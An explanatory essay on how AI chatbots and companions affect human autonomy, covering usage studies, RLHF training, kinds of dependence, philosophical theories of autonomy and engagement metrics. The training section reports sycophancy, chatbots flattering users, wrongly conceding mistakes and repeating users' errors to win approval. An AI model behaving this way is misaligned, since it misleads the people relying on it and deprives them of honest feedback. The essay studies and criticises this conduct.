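# Passive Consumers or Active Agents: Human Autonomy and the Dependence Loop in AI Products

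## Passive use, active use and the dependence loop

AI products such as chatbots can leave people better able to pursue their own goals, or less able to manage without the product. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety study both outcomes, usually as questions of human autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own judgements and values. Much of the concern is about a feedback process, often called a dependence loop, in which using a product increases the need or desire to use it again.

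The same person can use a chatbot passively or actively. Suppose a tenant's heating fails. She asks a chatbot in one line for a message to her landlord and sends the reply unchanged. A month later, the landlord wants to keep her deposit. This time she writes the letter herself and asks the chatbot which of her points the landlord could dispute. It raises three objections. She rewrites a paragraph to address one, checks her lease because of another, and ignores the third because she knows first-hand that it is wrong.

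In the heating case she is close to being a passive consumer, someone who takes what a product supplies without setting the aim, judging the result or exercising the skill involved. With the deposit she is an active agent because she sets the aim, can judge and reject the result, and could change how she uses the product. The difference is one of degree. Even in the heating case, she made the decision to complain, and she would probably have noticed if the message had named the wrong flat. People also use products differently from task to task, so neither label describes a whole person. Passive use is often sensible, since few people need to get better at tasks like reporting a broken boiler.

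### What people do with a chatbot's answers

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to this distinction. They had a language model sort 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April and May 2026. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. This hands-off pattern varied widely by task, accounting for 58.7% of conversations about making presentation decks but only 4.9% of those seeking personal medical guidance. Users reworked the output far more often than they used it unchanged, and unmodified use fell from 21% on trivial private tasks to 13% on those with the highest stakes.

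That looks like good news for active use, though the numbers call for some caution. The team tested each set of categories on ten hand-labelled conversations and refined its instructions until the model classified those same ten correctly, which is weak evidence that it classified the other quarter of a million correctly. Most users also gave vague, high-level goals, and in 41% of conversations they asked for everything at once, the lowest level for breaking up a task. A conversation can therefore count as human-led even when the chatbot does nearly all the skilled work. Because the researchers saw only aggregated data, they could not follow anyone over time to see whether a skill grew or faded.

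One of their comparisons does bear on the tenant's case. Across 19 countries, Claude taught users at about the same rate regardless of the country's AI readiness score, which rates how well its government can put AI to use. But users in higher-scoring countries asked for explanations more often (a correlation of 0.54) and took the output directly less often (−0.46). Nineteen countries is a small sample and the second correlation is barely statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that the product alone does not determine how actively people use it.

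### Assistants, companions and AI agents

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions and produce text, images or code on almost any subject. ChatGPT is the most widely used. In December 2026 the Chinese technology site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, cited a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. In June 2025, 29% of ChatGPT messages were about practical guidance, 24% were about seeking information and 24% were about writing, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

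Those three were still the leading uses a year later, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which also separates "asking" (seeking information or clarification) from "doing" (having ChatGPT produce an output or perform a task). People were more than twice as likely to use it for doing at work as outside work, where asking remained the largest category. Neither category is inherently active or passive, since a person may accept an answer without judging it or check every cell of a spreadsheet they asked ChatGPT to make.

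Companion apps are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often as a friend or partner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that some have tens of millions of active users. It cites a survey of 404 regular users in which enjoyment and curiosity were much more common reasons for continuing than companionship. The distinction between companion and assistant is not always clear, since people sometimes become attached to a general assistant they started using for work.

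AI agents carry out tasks such as booking, buying, editing files and sending messages, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives answers and the user decides what to do with each one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how more autonomous software goes longer without giving the user a say. In the meantime, the agent may have changed her files or accounts or contacted other people, and she may be unable to reverse it. Commercial products partly compensate for this. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), an economic model of how providers design such products, observes in a selection of them that those permitting more autonomous action also tend to have richer supervision tools. An agent's user may therefore have better controls than a chatbot's user but fewer chances to use them.

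### How a chatbot is trained

All of these products usually rest on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers tune the model further. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score $r$, and in the usual version the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

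$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so a lead of one point means that raters pick A about 73% of the time. The chatbot next generates a great many answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now add ratings from other AI models, and tasks such as mathematics and coding where a computer can check the result, but human approval still shapes much of how a chatbot talks to people.

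Raters prefer the answer that seems better when they read it. If they lean even slightly towards answers that agree with them, the preference model learns to score agreement highly, and training pushes the chatbot towards it. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of chatbots for individual users, lists some of its forms, including wrongly admitting to mistakes when challenged and repeating users' own errors.

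*Ask ChatGPT* traces sycophancy to the human-feedback stage as its likely origin, and Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that training too hard for human approval can produce it. The guide also calls sycophancy a tactic that companies use to retain users. This separate claim is harder to establish, because the training method can produce flattery even when the developer doesn't want it, though a company could also notice that flattery keeps people coming back and be slow to fix it. Either way, sycophancy is particularly damaging to active use. The tenant who pastes in her deposit letter wants to know where it is weak. If the chatbot just praises the letter, she learns nothing from it, even though she has done everything an active user should do.

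### Skill, attachment and judgement

A person is dependent on a product if they function worse or feel distress without it, so frequent use alone is not dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, uses this distinction in its rating instructions, which require the rater to consider how the person copes without access to the AI. Someone who copes as usual is rated "none" for dependence, however heavy their use. Under these instructions, regularly consulting the chatbot while also seeing a therapist and talking to friends is quite different from relying on the chatbot alone.

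*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, similarly looks at what became secondary to use. One user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Frequency of use is still a clue to dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, dependent participants reported using chatbots significantly more often than the others did. But frequent use doesn't prove dependence, since a heavy user may simply have found a good tool.

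Dependence can take hold of different things:

- Practical dependence concerns skill. The person does a task worse alone, because the ability has faded through lack of practice (deskilling) or never formed.
- Emotional dependence concerns attachment. The person feels distress when the product is gone, or cannot settle without it.
- Dependence on judgement concerns beliefs, values and decisions. The person no longer works out what to think or do without consulting the product.

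Dependence on judgement is the hardest to see from outside, because the advice may be excellent. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, argues that the problem is who makes the decision, not how accurate it is. Over long use, a person may stop forming her own reasons, tolerating indecision, and consulting people who might disagree with her. To test for each kind of dependence, one could take the chatbot away from the tenant for a month, compare a letter she writes without it with her old ones, ask her how the month felt, and see whether she could make up her mind about suing her landlord.

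Technical AI research has paid little attention to any of this. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) treats deskilling and addiction as separate risks, linking addiction to attachment, and reports a search for both in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, the search found ten on threats to cognition and mental health. Two concerned addiction and none concerned deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and these conferences exclude most human–computer interaction research, where much of the work on dependence appears. The gap is therefore in the research community closest to the people who build the models.

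### The loop in four steps

Writers use "dependence loop" and "dependency loop" loosely, and neither term has one agreed definition. A version definite enough to check against evidence runs as follows:

1. The product meets a need easily.
2. The person practises the skill less, or turns less to other people.
3. The next need is more likely to go to the product.
4. The company's measurements record the added use as success, and the company adjusts the product accordingly.

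The start of the loop is hard to object to because people want these products to make things easier. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* named efficiency as a cause of dependence, along with chronic use and delegation, which means letting the AI do a task or make a decision they would otherwise have handled themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that people often delegate because it is convenient, so any measure that compels them to work without AI takes away some of the benefit they came for.

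People lose practice through cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid to reduce their own mental work. Offloading is not harmful in itself and can free attention for something better. People can also lose practice at relating to others because a chatbot, unlike a friend, is available at any hour. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how technology affects the self, connects constant availability with emotional dependence and a narrower range of relationships. It cites a study of young adults who were writing about their own identities. They frequently turned to AI when working with friends and family became difficult, and so risked losing conversations on which their resilience depended. Meeting a need with AI does not always lead to a loss of practice. The tenant who tested her deposit letter got what she needed and also got some practice at writing letters.

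A company can measure whether users bring their next need to its product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The dependence loop would produce this increase, but so would people gradually discovering a useful tool. The sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025, with activity up to the end of May 2026, so only accounts opened by about the start of December can have reached the six-month mark. The product also changed during this period, with a new image generator arriving in April. Distinguishing dependence from discovery would require knowing how the same people manage without ChatGPT, which message counts don't measure.

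Observing fewer people more closely gives a better view of how dependence develops. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, describes some users becoming dependent on a chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly given them support. One participant confided in the chatbot about possibly losing her boyfriend, and told it she was sad to be talking to an AI because she felt she had no one else to turn to. It is hard to tell from her case whether the reliance or the lack of other people came first. How far dependence goes depends on how quickly reliance grows and how quickly the alternatives weaken, and a mathematical model can describe this relationship exactly.

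Writing for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) cites the same 50% rise in messages as a sign of strength and explains that the business model lets the company earn revenue as use grows. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI listed total time spent and "record engagement" among its signs of momentum. None of this shows that OpenAI sets out to make anyone dependent. But the message count rises whether the tenant is getting better or worse at writing letters, so a company that adjusts its product to raise the count will strengthen both active and passive use without distinguishing between them.

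The first three steps can happen without bad intent or an engagement target. Suppose the tenant runs a free model offline on her own laptop. No company earns anything from her use or knows about it, but after two years of sending whatever the model writes, she may still lose the ability to draft a letter on her own.

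## When depending on a tool reduces a person's autonomy

A tenant who can no longer draft a letter has lost an ability, but she may not have lost any autonomy, because she still decides what to complain about and whether to take her landlord to court. Most people can't make shoes or set a broken bone, and few people would call them less autonomous for it.

If dependence means functioning worse without a product, a short-sighted driver depends on her glasses. She may know the local roads less well because of her GPS, though she still picks the destination. She gives up more to her doctor, because she takes pills without being able to check the prescription. Few people would say any of this makes her less self-governing, so dependence must have some further feature when it reduces autonomy.

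The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom is the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns the desires and values behind the act and whether they are really the person's own. Autonomy can also be local: an addicted smoker may run the rest of her life perfectly well. Spectacles change what the driver can do and leave her reasons for doing it alone. Three uses of AI are harder to sort:

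- A programmer has used an AI coding assistant for years and can no longer write a working program without it.
- A man on dating apps has a chatbot write his messages, including the affectionate ones, and sends them as his own.
- Another man asks a chatbot each morning how to spend the day and does what it suggests.

Both men's habits are based on those of one real person. Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, describes a friend who uses ChatGPT for hours a day, asking it where to eat, what to text women and what to do when he gets up. Bi calls him one of the smartest people he knows. ChatGPT has so much information about him that it recommends better restaurants than he finds himself. Bi tells the story as a warning, but anyone who thinks the friend is wrong to rely on ChatGPT has to explain why he should give up its better recommendations.

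### Choosing one's own plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave three objections to doing whatever is customary. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. The custom may be sound in general but wrong for a particular person. And even if the custom is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom gives him no practice in choosing.

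A chatbot that knows its user well can answer the first two complaints better than a Victorian village could, because it draws on far more experience and can fit its advice to the person. The complaint about practice still applies. Mill wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee consequences, gather material, decide, and hold to the decision, while letting the world choose for him takes only the ability to imitate.

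Mill conceded that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but he objected to what the person would become. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try court cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange actual men and women for them, however good the work. His objection therefore applies even if the chatbot gives excellent advice.

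The man with the daily plan most clearly fails this standard, since he has handed over the plan Mill wanted people to choose for themselves. The dater gives up some practice in what Mill called "discriminative feeling". The programmer also gives up practice, but writing loops by hand is central to few people's plan of life.

Mill gives less guidance on how far to take his argument that mental powers, like muscles, improve with use. Taken alone, it applies to every skill and would have people give up calculators. He also wrote that a person exercises these powers in proportion to how much of his conduct he decides for himself, but someone who deliberated over every small purchase would have no time left to choose a plan of life. Mill also treated other people's experience as evidence that deserves deference, and left each person to work out which parts applied to him. Someone who reads a chatbot's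 plan, crosses out half of it and knows why is doing roughly what Mill recommended.

### Endorsing one's own desires

A later group of philosophers cared less about how much a person chooses than about whether they endorse the desires they act on. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished a first-order desire, such as wanting a drug, from a second-order desire, a desire about one's desires. The important kind of second-order desire is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action.

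Frankfurt used addicts to show the difference. An unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, even though he wants his desire to resist to be the one he acts on. A "wanton" addict has no view about which desire he should act on. A willing addict is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug freely but still lacks free will, because his craving matches the desire he wants to act on only by luck, and he would have taken the drug even if he had wanted to resist.

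Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defined autonomy as a person's capacity to reflect critically on his preferences and either accept them or try to change them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar definition and adds that the person must be able to act on the desires he endorses. Theories like these are procedural, meaning that they set conditions on how someone arrives at a desire but not on what he may desire. Dworkin accepted that choosing the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make a person less autonomous.

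By this standard, the programmer keeps her autonomy if she has thought about it and would rather finish software than write it by hand. The dater may not endorse what he is doing if he would be mortified for the woman to find out. The man with the daily plan seems to keep his autonomy, because he thinks the advice is good and happily follows it. His autonomy is reduced only if, like the willing addict, he would keep asking for advice even after he came to dislike doing so.

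That verdict seems too lenient, as a well-known example in feminist philosophy shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She does all of this wholeheartedly, so she seems to be autonomous under Frankfurt's theory, as would a man who followed his chatbot's instructions just as wholeheartedly.

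Endorsement can also mean little if it comes after a person has grown dependent on a tool. The same article describes adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. In Jon Elster's example, a fox can't reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Suppose the dater tries to write his own messages after a year of AI help, finds that he can't, and concludes that he never cared about writing them. He may sincerely endorse using the AI, but he endorses it partly because using it has changed what he can do.

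### Autonomy through other people

Some early feminist writers distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to praise the self-made man who needs nobody. Later ones rebuilt it as relational autonomy. On the causal version, people develop the ability to govern themselves through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and bad relationships can stunt it. Constitutive versions go further and treat social conditions as part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the significant choices in her life, whatever she thinks of her situation.

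If relational accounts of autonomy are right, dependence does not by itself reduce a person's autonomy. A pupil depends heavily on a good teacher and becomes more capable. For a chatbot, the useful question is how depending on it affects the person. A programmer whose assistant explains each fix may be in the pupil's position, but one who accepts every fix without reading it is not.

Relational theories add the most to the dater's case, because his messages are supposed to be half of a relationship. People find out what they feel and whom they like partly by flirting badly, being misunderstood and trying again. He has a language model do that part for him. This affects the autonomy of the woman he is messaging as well as his own, because she is deciding whether to meet him partly on evidence that he didn't produce.

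Andrea Westlund argues that a person can be autonomously committed even to norms that subordinate her, as long as she is answerable to others for that commitment. This condition also bears on the man with the daily plan. If someone asks why he spent Saturday at a museum, he can say that the chatbot suggested it and is usually right. That is about as good a reason as a friend's tip, and it is good enough for a Saturday, but it would be a poor answer if someone asked why he had left his job.

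### Competence and authenticity in one domain

These theories mostly judge whole lives or single desires. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) work between these levels, looking at autonomy within a domain, an area of skill in which someone uses an AI system's output to make a decision. They divide this autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and authenticity, which requires that the values guiding those judgements be the person's own, undistorted by illegitimate outside influence. A doctor could lose either part in diagnosis while keeping both in every other domain.

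Competence can suffer immediately, because AI systems give few signs that they are failing. A broken shovel looks broken. Radiologists learn to pause when a patient breathes during an MRI scan, because they know the image will be inaccurate. But an AI system's wrong answer often looks exactly like a right one and may carry a high confidence rating, so the user can't tell when to rely on it and when to check. Buijsman and colleagues treat this as a failure of metacognition, a person's ability to monitor and steer her own thinking. Some users then trust the system too much and others too little, and both groups make worse decisions by their own standards.

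Competence can also fade in two ways that make each other worse. In cognitive deskilling, a person loses the knowledge or practice that judgement requires. In metacognitive deskilling, she loses confidence in decisions she makes without AI. Someone with both is less likely to spot an error and less likely to trust herself when she does.

The usual test of authenticity is whether a decision fits the values the person already holds. A hiring manager who believes in fairness may act against that belief by letting a biased filter cut 250 applicants to five or six. Buijsman and colleagues worry more that using a tool may change the values themselves. They suggest that, at a minimum, a person must be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't ask whether it fits who she is.

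Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote posts about social media with an AI assistant that researchers had biased for or against it. The bias showed up in the posts and in the opinions people gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues consider a shift in values harder to repair than a loss of skill. Taking the AI away may restore the skill, but someone whose values have shifted has to use those same values to work out which ones are her own.

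The evidence for lasting change is thin. "Passive Consumers or Active Agents" cites studies that measured people soon after they used AI, and uses the word "postulate" for the build-up over years. The paper's awareness condition also excludes less than it might seem to. Everyone absorbs values from parents, friends and newspapers without noticing, but could notice most of them in principle. An AI system's influence meets the condition in the same way unless something about it makes the change in values unusually hard to detect.

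Their point about lost skills is more useful for sorting the cases. They write that if a coder loses some of her ability to program alone, this may be unproblematic as long as what she produces with AI is better than what she could manage before. People often accept less autonomy in one task to gain more in pursuing their higher-level goals. Losing control over decisions and values is much more worrying. The programmer gives up a means of reaching her goal but keeps the goal itself. The man with the daily plan can't make that trade, because deciding how to spend one's days is a large part of how people set goals in the first place, so there may be no higher-level goal for his loss to serve.

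The programmer's loss of coding skill may still be harmful, though. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic with little harm, but Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI is different because calculators are far more reliable and their serious failures are easier to spot. They also argue that coding teaches people how programs work, which they need to know to judge code and find faults. So her loss is harmless only while she keeps that understanding, and she may not keep it if she never writes code. Better models narrow the gap in reliability, but they don't obviously make failures easier to spot. As Buijsman and colleagues note about self-driving cars and similar systems, people struggle to keep paying attention when failures are rare.

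### The engagement that devices remove

The philosopher Albert Borgmann described a loss that measures of skill and output can miss. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compared a wood stove with central heating. The stove warmed the house and gave the family a place to gather and jobs to do, such as cutting wood and tending the fire. Central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann called the warmth a commodity and the machinery that delivers it a device. A good device supplies its commodity instantly, everywhere, safely and without effort, and keeps its workings out of sight. The effort, skill and company that once came with the commodity disappear, a pattern Borgmann called the device paradigm.

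Borgmann wanted people to protect what he called focal practices, such as cooking a meal and eating it together, where much of the value comes from doing them. He was not asking people to give up conveniences such as central heating. Ivan Illich had earlier raised a related worry about whether people control their tools or serve them.

The dater fits this pattern closely. The commodity is a charming message, and the engagement is the ten minutes spent thinking about one particular woman, trying out a joke and wondering whether it is too much. The chatbot is the better tool if all he wants is a date, but if he wants to get to know her, it removes much of the point of writing to her. Whether the programmer loses something similar depends on the person, since some people love the puzzle of writing code and others only want the app.

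Borgmann's argument is limited because it concerns what makes a life good, and a person can autonomously choose a more convenient but less rich life. He can explain what the dater is missing without showing that the dater has lost control of his life. The stove example also makes the older way of life look better than it was, because somebody had to get up in the cold to light the stove and may have preferred central heating.

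### McCord's case against handing over deliberation

Brendan McCord, who founded the Cosmos Institute to train and fund people building AI for human flourishing, makes that stronger claim. He warns that AI could become an "autocomplete for life". The institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* draws on Aristotle, Wilhelm von Humboldt and Mill to define autonomy. By this definition, people are autonomous when they have learned through practice to think well about how they should live, to change their minds in light of experience, and to act on their conclusions. They also need to live among people who respect the same ability in one another. Because the ability depends on practice, people can lose it by not using it, even if no one takes it from them.

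McCord's main opponent is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Brave New World?* (2025) argues that AI "choice engines" could greatly improve people's welfare. A choice engine would help consumers overcome the poor information and behavioural biases that lead them to leave their future selves worse off, and it would preserve their autonomy by leaving them largely free to choose. For example, someone buying a car would get a recommendation that accounted for fuel costs she tends to ignore, and she could still buy a different car.

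In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, McCord replies that Sunstein protects agency when he should protect autonomy. Agency is the capacity to get what one wants, while autonomy is deciding what to want and by what standards. A choice engine can raise agency while lowering autonomy. The car buyer may get a better car without working out whether she cares more about price or safety. This hardly matters if it happens once, but McCord is concerned about someone who relies on the engine for every significant choice over a decade.

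He describes the process as a ratchet. The engine outperforms her judgement, so it is rational for her to defer to it. Deferring gives her less practice, so her judgement weakens, the engine's lead grows, and deferring becomes even more rational. None of this requires a mistake on her part or bad intent from the company. She can opt out at any time, but by the end she has lost the judgement she would need to benefit from doing so.

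The ratchet argument is weakest at its middle step, which requires that deferring about cars weakens her judgement more generally, or at least leaves her worse at choosing cars. It might do neither if the engine's recommendations come with explanations and she pays attention to them. McCord cites experiments on exam marks, coding speed and how accurately people judge their own performance. These measure real abilities, but not the ability to decide what one wants.

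A second argument in the same essay applies even if no skill fades. A choice engine is supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, so someone or something has to determine which of their wants are biases. A 10 p.m. snack can be a failure of self-control for one man and the best part of the day for another. If the system classifies the snack for him, it has begun to set the standard by which he judges his own life. McCord calls this "constitutional drift" and points out that it feels like self-improvement to the person experiencing it.

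Refusing help can also reduce autonomy. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people without AI support may be so overwhelmed by complex decisions that they lose agency, while people with AI support may lose autonomy to whoever controls how the choices are framed. The man with the daily plan may have started asking because he couldn't decide anything at all. If so, McCord's alternative of working it out himself may not have been available to him.

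### When the tool is part of the thinking

Every argument so far depends on a distinction between the person and the tool. Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that distinction in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address was partly in the notebook even before he looked it up.

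Clark and Chalmers counted an object as part of the mind only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. When a tool meets the conditions, asking what Otto could do without it is like asking what Inga could do without part of her brain. Taking the notebook away would injure him, and how he managed afterward would not show how autonomous he had been with it.

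This is a strong reply on behalf of the programmer. If her assistant is always available and reliable, her skill may now belong to her and the assistant together. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* grades technologies by whether they augment people, configure their choices, simulate their judgement or replace it, and similarly concedes that even under autopilot a pilot's autonomy can reappear in design and oversight. A programmer who specifies and reviews software still exercises her judgement, but at different stages of the work.

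Otto's notebook is an awkward model for a chatbot because it gives back what he put in, whereas a chatbot composes something new each time, and a company can change how it does so overnight. Otto's automatic trust in the notebook made it a good candidate for being part of his mind, but automatic trust in a tool that fails without warning is what Buijsman and colleagues fear. If an assistant is part of someone's mind, whoever retrains it is altering that mind, which is a reason to want more control over the assistant. The extended mind therefore does little to resolve the case of the man with the daily plan, who still needs to know whose values guide his chatbot even if it counts as part of him.

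### Deferring to someone who knows better

A patient who overrules her oncologist because she prefers to think for herself isn't a model of autonomy. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts is sometimes more rational than thinking a question through alone, since nobody has the time or training to check most of what they believe. Joseph Raz made a related argument about authority, that a person is normally justified in following someone's directions if this helps her act on the reasons she already has better than her own judgement would.

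Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* attacks deference to AI, but it first sets out four arguments for it: people neglect large-scale and long-term harms, are confused about morality, fail to coordinate, and are bad at satisfying their own preferences. The last argument is the friend's defence. He wants good dinners and interesting days, but he is mediocre at arranging them and the chatbot is better.

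Deferring to an expert is rational only if one has grounds for choosing that expert. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), listed the evidence available to a layperson: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people say about them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The programmer can check the track record by running the software, at least for visible faults, and the diner can check it too. The man with the daily plan has much less evidence, because he can't see how his days would have gone without it. McCord adds in the essay that if an AI system shapes someone's preferences while satisfying them, that person's satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was good.

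Raz also thought deference has a limit, because in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Whom to love is an obvious candidate. A matchmaker might well choose better partners than most people do, but most people would still want the final say. Deference to experts therefore resolves the programmer's case and the restaurant recommendations, but not the affectionate messages. It applies to the daily plan only when the man is asking how to reach a goal. An expert can tell him how to get fit by June, but nobody else has a track record of judging whether getting fit is worth his evenings.

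### Independence for disabled users

Disability activists in the independent living movement, which grew up in the United States around 1970, rejected the idea that independence means doing everything oneself. A person who needs help getting dressed can be independent if she decides who helps her, when and how. By that standard, an AI system can greatly increase a person's independence. A blind man who uses an app to read his post no longer has to share his bank statements with a neighbour.

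This reply casts doubt on quick judgements about the dater. Suppose he has a motor disability and can type only a few words a minute. He enters "loved tonight, nervous, again soon?", a language model turns it into three sentences, and he rejects the first version because it sounds too smooth. AI wrote the messages, but they are also his, because he supplied the feeling and could tell when the wording was wrong. The original case looked bad because the man might have had nothing in particular to say, and the model wrote a good message for him anyway.

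A similar distinction applies to daily planning. Some people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder know what they want to do but struggle to start or to put it in order. A chatbot that turns their own list into a timetable helps much as spectacles do. If it supplies the list, it is also being used to choose what they do, even if the screen looks the same. Autonomy therefore can't be tested just by removing the tool and measuring what the person can do without it, because many disabled users would fail that test even though the tool lets them live more self-directed lives.

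### Three tests

The tests that still hold after these replies apply to one person's particular use of a product, so the same product can pass with one user and fail with another.

Depending on a tool endangers a person's autonomy when they lose an ability that was their only way to judge the tool. Someone who has forgotten long division can still rely on a calculator, because it almost never fails and a wildly wrong total is easy to notice. A patient never had a doctor's knowledge, but second opinions, licensing and the courts provide some of the checks she can't make herself.

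The next question is whether the person would endorse the dependence if she knew its effects. This test keeps what Frankfurt and Dworkin got right and adds the knowledge that the Deferential Wife and the fox seem to lack. Continued use doesn't show endorsement, because people keep doing many things they wouldn't endorse. But if the tool has changed her values, she will judge the dependence by those changed values, and nobody has fully solved this problem. It might help to ask her again after a month without the tool, or to ask friends who knew her before she used it. Researchers have begun to look for such changes in real conversations. They use the term "situational disempowerment", which covers false beliefs, borrowed value judgements and actions against one's own values.

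The final test is whether the person could leave. McCord is right that a "cancel" button isn't enough to show this. A short-sighted driver can never give up spectacles, but they don't reduce her autonomy, because she can change opticians and no optician gains a say in where she drives. Leaving should therefore include switching to another supplier or another kind of help, as well as relearning the skill. Bi's friend would find even switching hard, because the quality of ChatGPT's advice depends largely on how much information it has about him.

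| Case | Can they still judge the tool? | Would they endorse it, knowing the effects? | Could they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes, while she can read code and trace a fault | Probably, if she now builds better things | Yes, if another assistant would do or she could retrain |
| Dating messages | He can tell whether a message works, less easily whether he means it | Doubtful, if he hides it from the woman who reads them | Easily at first, but less so once she expects the chatbot's style |
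| Daily plan | Not if he has stopped forming views about what is worth doing | Hard to know, since the advice may have shaped his standards | Formally yes, but he may have no plans of his own to go back to |

Failing the test of judgement is the most serious failure because it undermines the other two tests. A person who can't tell good advice from bad doesn't know how the dependence affects her, so she can't knowingly endorse it or notice when she should leave. The patient can manage without this judgement because other people check her doctor's work, but nobody checks the daily plan except the man who follows it.

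## Engagement as the measure of success

A company that runs a chatbot can easily record how much time each customer spends on it, how many messages they send and how often they return, but it usually has no record of whether they benefit. If a man lets the chatbot plan his days, for example, the company can see that he opens it every morning but not whether his days have improved. A company that sincerely wants people to do well may therefore put its effort into getting them to use the product more. How serious a mistake this is depends on how closely use tracks benefit.

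### Do people use what serves them?

Economists have a good reason to treat use as evidence of benefit. The doctrine of consumer sovereignty, a term William Hutt popularised in the 1930s, holds that buyers' choices should decide what firms produce, because people generally know their own interests better than anyone else. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference (1938) added a way to infer wants from choices. If a shopper could have had either of two goods and took one, she has shown that she prefers it.

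ChatGPT's users could switch to a rival or close the app, but more than a billion people keep coming back, so it is natural to conclude that they find it useful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), quotes OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong as saying that the company pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

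John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that people want many things only because producers have persuaded them to, so production creates the wants that it then satisfies. He called this the dependence effect, referring to wants that depend on production, not to a person's dependence on a product. If demons filled a man each morning with a craving for silk shirts or orange squash, Galbraith wrote, there would be every reason to find him some. He thought the case would be weaker if the man had bred the demons himself and each new shirt stirred them up further.

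Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex. Novelists create the demand for their own novels, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek was right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from, but a narrower version of Galbraith's point still holds. If a company can make people want its product more, a rise in use doesn't show that the product has improved. The manufacturers Galbraith described needed advertising to do this, whereas an AI company can adjust the product itself, using records of how people respond to it.

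### How a well-meaning company can misread its users

How much people use a product can mislead even a company that isn't trying to create new wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model an online platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped somebody would move the bowl so they would stop eating.

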